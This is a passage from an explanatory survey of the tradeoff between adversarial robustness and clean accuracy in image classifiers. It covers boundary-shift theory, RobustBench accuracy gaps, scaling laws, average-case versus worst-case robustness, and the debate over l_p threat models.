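The radius also matters more generally. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study two overlapping classes, with no restriction on the classifier, and ask how far the decision boundary moves when we minimise the robust error instead of the clean error.

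One input value is enough to see the effect. Near zero, let class −1 have density 1 and class +1 have density 1 + x, up to a common factor. The clean error is lowest if we predict +1 for x > 0, where class +1 is more common. With an adversary and a threshold t, the model fails on class −1 above t − ε and on class +1 below t + ε. The best threshold makes the two densities at those points equal:

$$1=1+t+\epsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=-\epsilon.$$

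The boundary has moved by ε, but this adds only ε²/2 to the clean error because the classes are almost equally likely between the old and new boundaries.

Morris and colleagues prove that the boundary moves by at most a constant times ε if it is smooth, or a constant times √ε if it has corners. The square root arises because the adversary rounds off corners, and a tighter curve increases the robust error. The result holds for a ball in any norm, though the definition of smoothness depends on the norm. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, this is 0.999, which allows almost any movement.

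The new theorem is still far from predicting how much accuracy is lost to robustness on real images. For smooth boundaries, the constant grows in proportion to d. The version for finite data needs at least about $\epsilon^{-3d/2}$ examples, which is more than $10^{6900}$ for CIFAR-10 at the usual radius. The theorem does show that the lost accuracy shrinks to zero with the radius, if the model is flexible enough and the densities cross cleanly at the boundary. Nakkiran argued in 2019 that the model's flexibility is decisive, using a problem on which every linear classifier has a severe trade-off.

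| Account | Main assumption | Source of the cost | Cost with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | the adversary can reverse the weak features | data distribution | remains |
| Zhang and colleagues, interval example | the labels alternate within the radius | data distribution | remains |
| Nakkiran | only linear classifiers | model class | remains |
| Javanmard and colleagues | noisy targets, linear model | data distribution, plus sample size | remains |
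| Raghunathan and colleagues | perturbations never change the right answer | sample size | disappears |
| Yang and colleagues | the classes are far apart | training method and poor generalisation | avoidable in principle |
| Morris and colleagues | any classifier, overlapping classes | data distribution | remains, but shrinks with the radius |

These accounts leave out the optimiser almost entirely, comparing the best models of each kind whether or not gradient descent finds them. Kinks in the robust loss could also reduce accuracy by hindering optimisation. But the networks of Yang and colleagues fitted their attacked training images well, so slow or failed optimisation probably caused only a small part of their loss of accuracy.

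### How large the cost is now

Papers on robust training usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this comparison for all 186 robust models in RobustBench's four rankings.

| Ranking | Models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to an ordinary network of the same architecture | Ten most robust models: gap to the best ordinary network |
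|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.9 points | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 14.0 points | 21.2 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 13.1 points |

The fourth column covers only the 90 models whose exact architecture has a published result for ordinary training. It measures the drop in accuracy from robust training better than the last column, which also reflects differences in architecture and training data. On CIFAR-10, the drop is about twice as large under $\ell_\infty$ as under $\ell_2$, as expected, since the $\ell_\infty$ ball allows longer perturbations. The drop is much larger on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many training images per class.

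Some of these gaps are probably underestimated, because the robust networks often train on additional images, real or synthetic, and the ordinary baselines come from older training recipes. When an architecture has no published baseline, Bunzel uses the baseline of a related one, which can be misleading. For example, one robust WideResNet-70-16, with about 267 million parameters, appears to beat ordinary training by 0.17 points, but its baseline is a WideResNet-40-8 with about 36 million.

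The most robust network in each ranking uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method by Amini and colleagues. After adversarial training, the method modifies the network to suppress small deviations of its internal features from their averages.

| Ranking | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 93.6% | 75.3% |
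| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | Swin-L | 197 million | 78.8% | 62.1% |

RobustBench has no $\ell_2$ ranking for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$, it ranks a different network first, with 73.71% robust accuracy, probably because a stronger attack has lowered the MeanSparse score there.

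Progress has come largely from bigger networks and more data. In 2023 Zekai Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with 50 million synthetic images and reached 93.3% clean and 70.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. RobustBench doesn't count synthetic images as extra data, so a network it lists as using no extra data may still have trained on them. The ImageNet models depend less on additional images, and 29 of the 30 use none.

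In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws that predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of synthetic data. Using these laws, they beat the previous record with a network that needed less computation, and a larger network of theirs now leads RobustBench. The laws also predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, and that getting much closer to that limit by scale alone is impractical.

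There has been little visible progress at the top of RobustBench since then. Its newest entry still dated from 2024 when Bunzel compiled the figures in July 2026. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that its changes to PGD training and to MART, a variant that emphasises misclassified images, improve both clean and robust accuracy on two smaller networks, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10. Such a gain shows that the earlier methods were not at the limit, but we can't infer from it how much of the gap to ordinary training is avoidable.

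Combining networks can also reduce the drop in clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues, mixes the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. It has the highest clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ ranking, 95.2%, which is 4.3 points below that of the best ordinary network.

### Average instead of worst-case perturbations

The loss of accuracy may be much smaller if we aim only for probabilistic robustness, the share of random perturbations that leave the prediction correct. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, if we add independent uniform noise between −0.06 and 0.06 to every weak feature, the noise almost cancels in the average of 10,000 features and accuracy stays at 99.86%. The worst perturbation of the same size reduces accuracy to 0.13%.

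Training for probabilistic robustness replaces the maximum over δ with a statistic of the loss under random perturbations. The simplest statistic is the average, and another is the average of the worst few per cent of losses, which approaches the maximum as that percentage shrinks. The plain average avoids the kinks of the robust loss. If the clean loss has smoothness constant $L_{\theta\theta}$ at every input, its average over any fixed distribution of perturbations has the same constant, whatever the norm or radius.

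*PRBench* compares adversarial training with training on random perturbations across 229 models, seven datasets and ten architectures. Training on random perturbations kept clean accuracy high and had smaller generalisation gaps, but provided less worst-case robustness. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy, but in most cases it improved probabilistic (average-case) robustness more than the methods designed for that purpose did.

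Whether to aim for average-case or worst-case robustness depends on where the perturbations come from. Sensor noise isn't chosen to fool the network, so average-case robustness is a reasonable target. An attacker who can compute gradients will find the worst-case perturbations even if they make up a tiny fraction of the l_p ball.

### Whether a small ball is the right requirement

Critics doubt that robustness to changes within a small $\ell_p$ ball justifies these drawbacks. A real attacker can make changes outside that ball, such as rotating a picture, putting a sticker on a street sign or photographing an object from an odd angle. A person would hardly notice an image moving sideways by one pixel, but the shift can change a pixel from black to white, which is about 32 times the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues concede that $\ell_p$ perturbations cover only a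 small part of the possible attacks. RobustBench began with $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ for convenience, because they are the most studied settings.

Networks can become robust to other perturbations without losing clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width. Training on the worst of ten random combinations of rotation and shift raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. The loss of clean accuracy therefore depends on the perturbation set, and we can't infer from results for $\ell_p$ balls how robustness affects clean accuracy in general.

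A ball can also be large enough to include perturbations that change what a person sees in the image. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. For those images, the assumption that perturbations never change the correct label fails at the standard radius, and a network with a perfect score would be misclassifying them.

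Defenders of $\ell_p$ balls reply that robustness within them is a minimal requirement. A network that changes its answer when each colour value moves by at most 8/255 can hardly be safe against an attacker with more freedom. The requirement is also easy to test, because the set has an exact definition, anyone can run the same attacks on it, and a single successful perturbation proves a failure. Some evidence suggests that meeting the requirement also brings networks closer to human vision. Tsipras and colleagues found that the input gradients of robust networks highlight features that people recognise, while those of ordinary networks look much less meaningful.

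The ambiguous images weaken this reply only a little. Even if we excuse failures on one image in ten, the best CIFAR-10 network still fails on about 16% of images that people can classify. Passing the test also would not show that a network is robust to rotations or stickers.
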